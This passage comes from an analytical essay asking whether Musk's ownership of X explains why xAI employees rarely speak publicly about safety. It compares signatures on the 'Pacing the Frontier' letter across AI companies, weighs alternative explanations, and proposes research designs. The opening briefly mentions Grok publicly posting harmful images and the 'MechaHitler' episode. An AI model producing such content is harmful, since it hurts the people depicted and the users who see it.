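Musk's ownership of X may even have helped expose the problem with Grok's images. Because xAI had built Grok into X, the chatbot posted many of the images as public replies, where journalists and researchers could find and count them. If people had made the same images in a separate app, outsiders would have had to rely on victims coming forward or someone at the company leaking the numbers. The "MechaHitler" episode also became public at once because Grok was posting on X.

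xAI's staff seldom spoke openly about any of this. CNN reported in January 2026 that three people who worked on safety at xAI had announced their departures on X in the preceding weeks, without giving a reason. One of the former employees who spoke to The Verge claimed that Musk had pushed for a less restricted model because he regarded safety measures as censorship, The Decoder reported. The Decoder also quotes an insider's description of life at the company: "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants." That describes fear of Musk as a boss, and would make just as much sense if he had never bought Twitter.

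### Who signed *Pacing the Frontier*

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wrote that AI might soon improve faster than people could understand or control it, but they were not yet asking for a slowdown. The letter allows a direct comparison between companies because staff at each could sign the same text.

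akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved the list of signatures that day, when it had 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced a comparison by Andrew Trask of the number of signers with the number of staff that LinkedIn showed for each company. The percentages in the last column use Trask's slightly later count of signatures.

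| Employer | Owns a large platform? | Signers | Anonymous | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | No | 533 | 24% | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | No | 330 | 18% | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | Yes | 191 | 35% | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | Yes | 62 | 18% | No figure | No figure |
| xAI | Yes | 0 | – | No figure | – |

Google's figure is rough because Trask seems to have based it on the staff of Google DeepMind, and some signers worked elsewhere in Google. The total later rose to 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

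Chance is a poor explanation for why no xAI employees signed. If each employee had the same 1.9% chance of signing as Google's, a company of 150 people would have only about a 5% chance of producing no signatures, and xAI is much larger. But people often sign because a colleague asks them to, so xAI's employees may not have signed because nobody there asked, whatever they thought.

Signing also took little defiance at the other companies. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). xAI's leaders gave employees no such encouragement, so signing would have been riskier there. The letter therefore shows what people are willing to say when their bosses agree.

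Google and Meta both own platforms, yet their employees have raised AI risks publicly, which counts against the idea that platform ownership generally silences staff. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google, commented under his own name, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". Michael Tontchev, who leads a safety evaluation platform at Meta, wrote that the means of controlling superhuman AI were "not on track to be ready". Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees also signed an open letter on military uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

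Employees of companies that own platforms weren't clearly more likely to sign anonymously, either. Google's staff were the most likely to do so, but Meta's were no more likely than OpenAI's. Meta had only 62 signers, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 28%, and its exact rank is weak evidence.

Google and Meta are an imperfect test, though, because their researchers usually use X to reach other AI researchers, and neither company owns X. xAI is the only major AI developer whose staff would be using their employer's own platform if they criticised it on X. Comparing companies therefore means comparing one company, xAI, with all the others.

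### Could something else explain xAI's silence?

The most obvious alternative explanation is that xAI had very few people whose job was to notice dangers. The Washington Post reported that its AI safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, compared with dozens at competitors. If each safety researcher had a 5% chance of speaking out publicly in a given year, a team of three would have a 14% chance of producing at least one warning, while a team of 60 would have a 95% chance. xAI could therefore have been silent in most years even if its staff were as willing to speak out as those at other companies.

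Companies also attract different people. Many researchers join Anthropic because they are worried about AI, and someone with the same worries would be less likely to join a company whose owner calls safety measures censorship. Anthropic's staff signed the July letter at three times the rate of OpenAI's, although neither company owns a platform. Companies can therefore differ greatly in hiring and culture even when they don't differ in platform ownership.

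Company size, which should increase the number of warnings, explains less. LinkedIn lists about as many OpenAI staff as Google AI staff, and Anthropic produced the most signatures despite being smaller. Lack of press interest explains even less, since few companies get as much attention as Musk's. The Verge, CNN, Business Insider and The Washington Post all reported on Grok's safety problems when they found people willing to talk.

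Loyalty and money are harder to dismiss as reasons for former staff to stay quiet. Some of xAI's early staff admired Musk, and many owned shares that became SpaceX shares after the merger. The Decoder reported that several people who left were using money from the merger to start their own companies. A founder who may need investors has good reasons not to attack a former employer, particularly one with Musk's connections.

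xAI's employees could also have been afraid of Musk for reasons unrelated to X, such as his record as an employer. Before he bought Twitter, SpaceX dismissed the employees who wrote its staff letter.

### What research on silence suggests

Employee silence is also common at companies that own no platform. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, published in 2003, Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in industries such as consulting, finance and media. Of these, 85% recalled feeling unable to raise at least one important problem with their bosses. The sample was small, but the result suggests that silence at xAI needs no special explanation, and that the thing to explain is why so many people at Anthropic and OpenAI speak up.

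Part of the answer may be that they know their colleagues agree. In 2013, the Pew Research Center asked 1,801 American adults whether they would discuss Edward Snowden's revelations about government surveillance. In person, 86% were willing to, but only 42% of Facebook and Twitter users were willing to post about them there. People who thought their co-workers shared their opinion were about three times as likely to say they would join a conversation about the revelations at work. This fits what happened after Coxon resigned, when one senior colleague's agreement made it easier for others to follow. It also suggests that silence at xAI can lead to more silence, because nobody there can see how many others are worried.

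Jon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) is closer to the worry about platform owners, because it studied people who changed their behaviour without being punished. It examined how often people read 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism. Views fell by nearly 30% after June 2013, when Snowden revealed how much the US government could see. An xAI engineer might avoid X for a similar reason, since its owner can see account data. But the comparison is weaker for engineers who criticise their employer under their own names, because the employer can identify them without special access.

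The best evidence on who exposes wrongdoing comes from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17%, more than the media (13%), industry regulators (13%), auditors (10%) or the securities regulator (7%). Of the employee whistleblowers who could be identified, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

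Financial rewards made a large difference to whether employees revealed fraud. In health care, where US law often lets whistleblowers claim part of the money the government recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. An AI researcher who warns about a dangerous model can seldom expect such a reward and may give up valuable shares, as Coxon did. If the same incentives apply in AI, paying or protecting whistleblowers could expose more risks than changing who owns a platform. Fraud is an imperfect comparison, however, because it leaves victims and accounting records, while a model that might help someone make a weapon may leave neither until it is too late.

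No published study appears to have tested whether people say less on a platform their employer controls. Nor does any published survey appear to have asked staff at several AI companies whether and where they would post a warning.

### What data would isolate the effect of ownership?

Musk bought Twitter before he founded xAI, so xAI has no pre-purchase period to use for comparison. Tesla and SpaceX offer a better test because they existed before the purchase. Researchers could count critical posts by the two companies' staff before and after October 2022, and do the same for similar companies that Musk doesn't own. Suppose critical posts at Tesla fell from six a year per 1,000 employees to two, while those at other carmakers fell from five to four. The estimated effect of the purchase would be the difference between the two declines, or three posts a year per 1,000 employees. Researchers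 would still have to allow for the dismissals at Twitter that November, which could have frightened Tesla's staff even if Musk had not kept the platform.

Other comparisons would help to rule out particular explanations:

- **Safety staffing.** Companies could publish how many people work on safety, so that researchers could compare warnings per safety employee.
- **Hiring.** Researchers could follow people who moved between OpenAI and xAI, and see whether the same person became quieter on X after joining xAI.
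- **Shares.** If former xAI staff start to criticise the company once they can freely sell their SpaceX shares, money was probably holding them back, since Musk will still own X.
- **Fear of Musk as an employer.** If xAI's staff criticise the company on LinkedIn or Bluesky but not on X, the platform itself probably matters. If they are silent everywhere, it probably doesn't.

A survey experiment would be the most direct test. Researchers could describe the same safety problem to AI staff at several companies and ask whether they would post about it under their own names. Half of the participants, chosen at random, would imagine that their employer owned the platform, and the other half that a competitor did. If 30% would post on the competitor's platform and 20% on their employer's, the researchers would need about 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That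 is less than half the number of people who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so recruiting them should be possible. However, those signers worry more about AI than their colleagues do, and none of them came from xAI.
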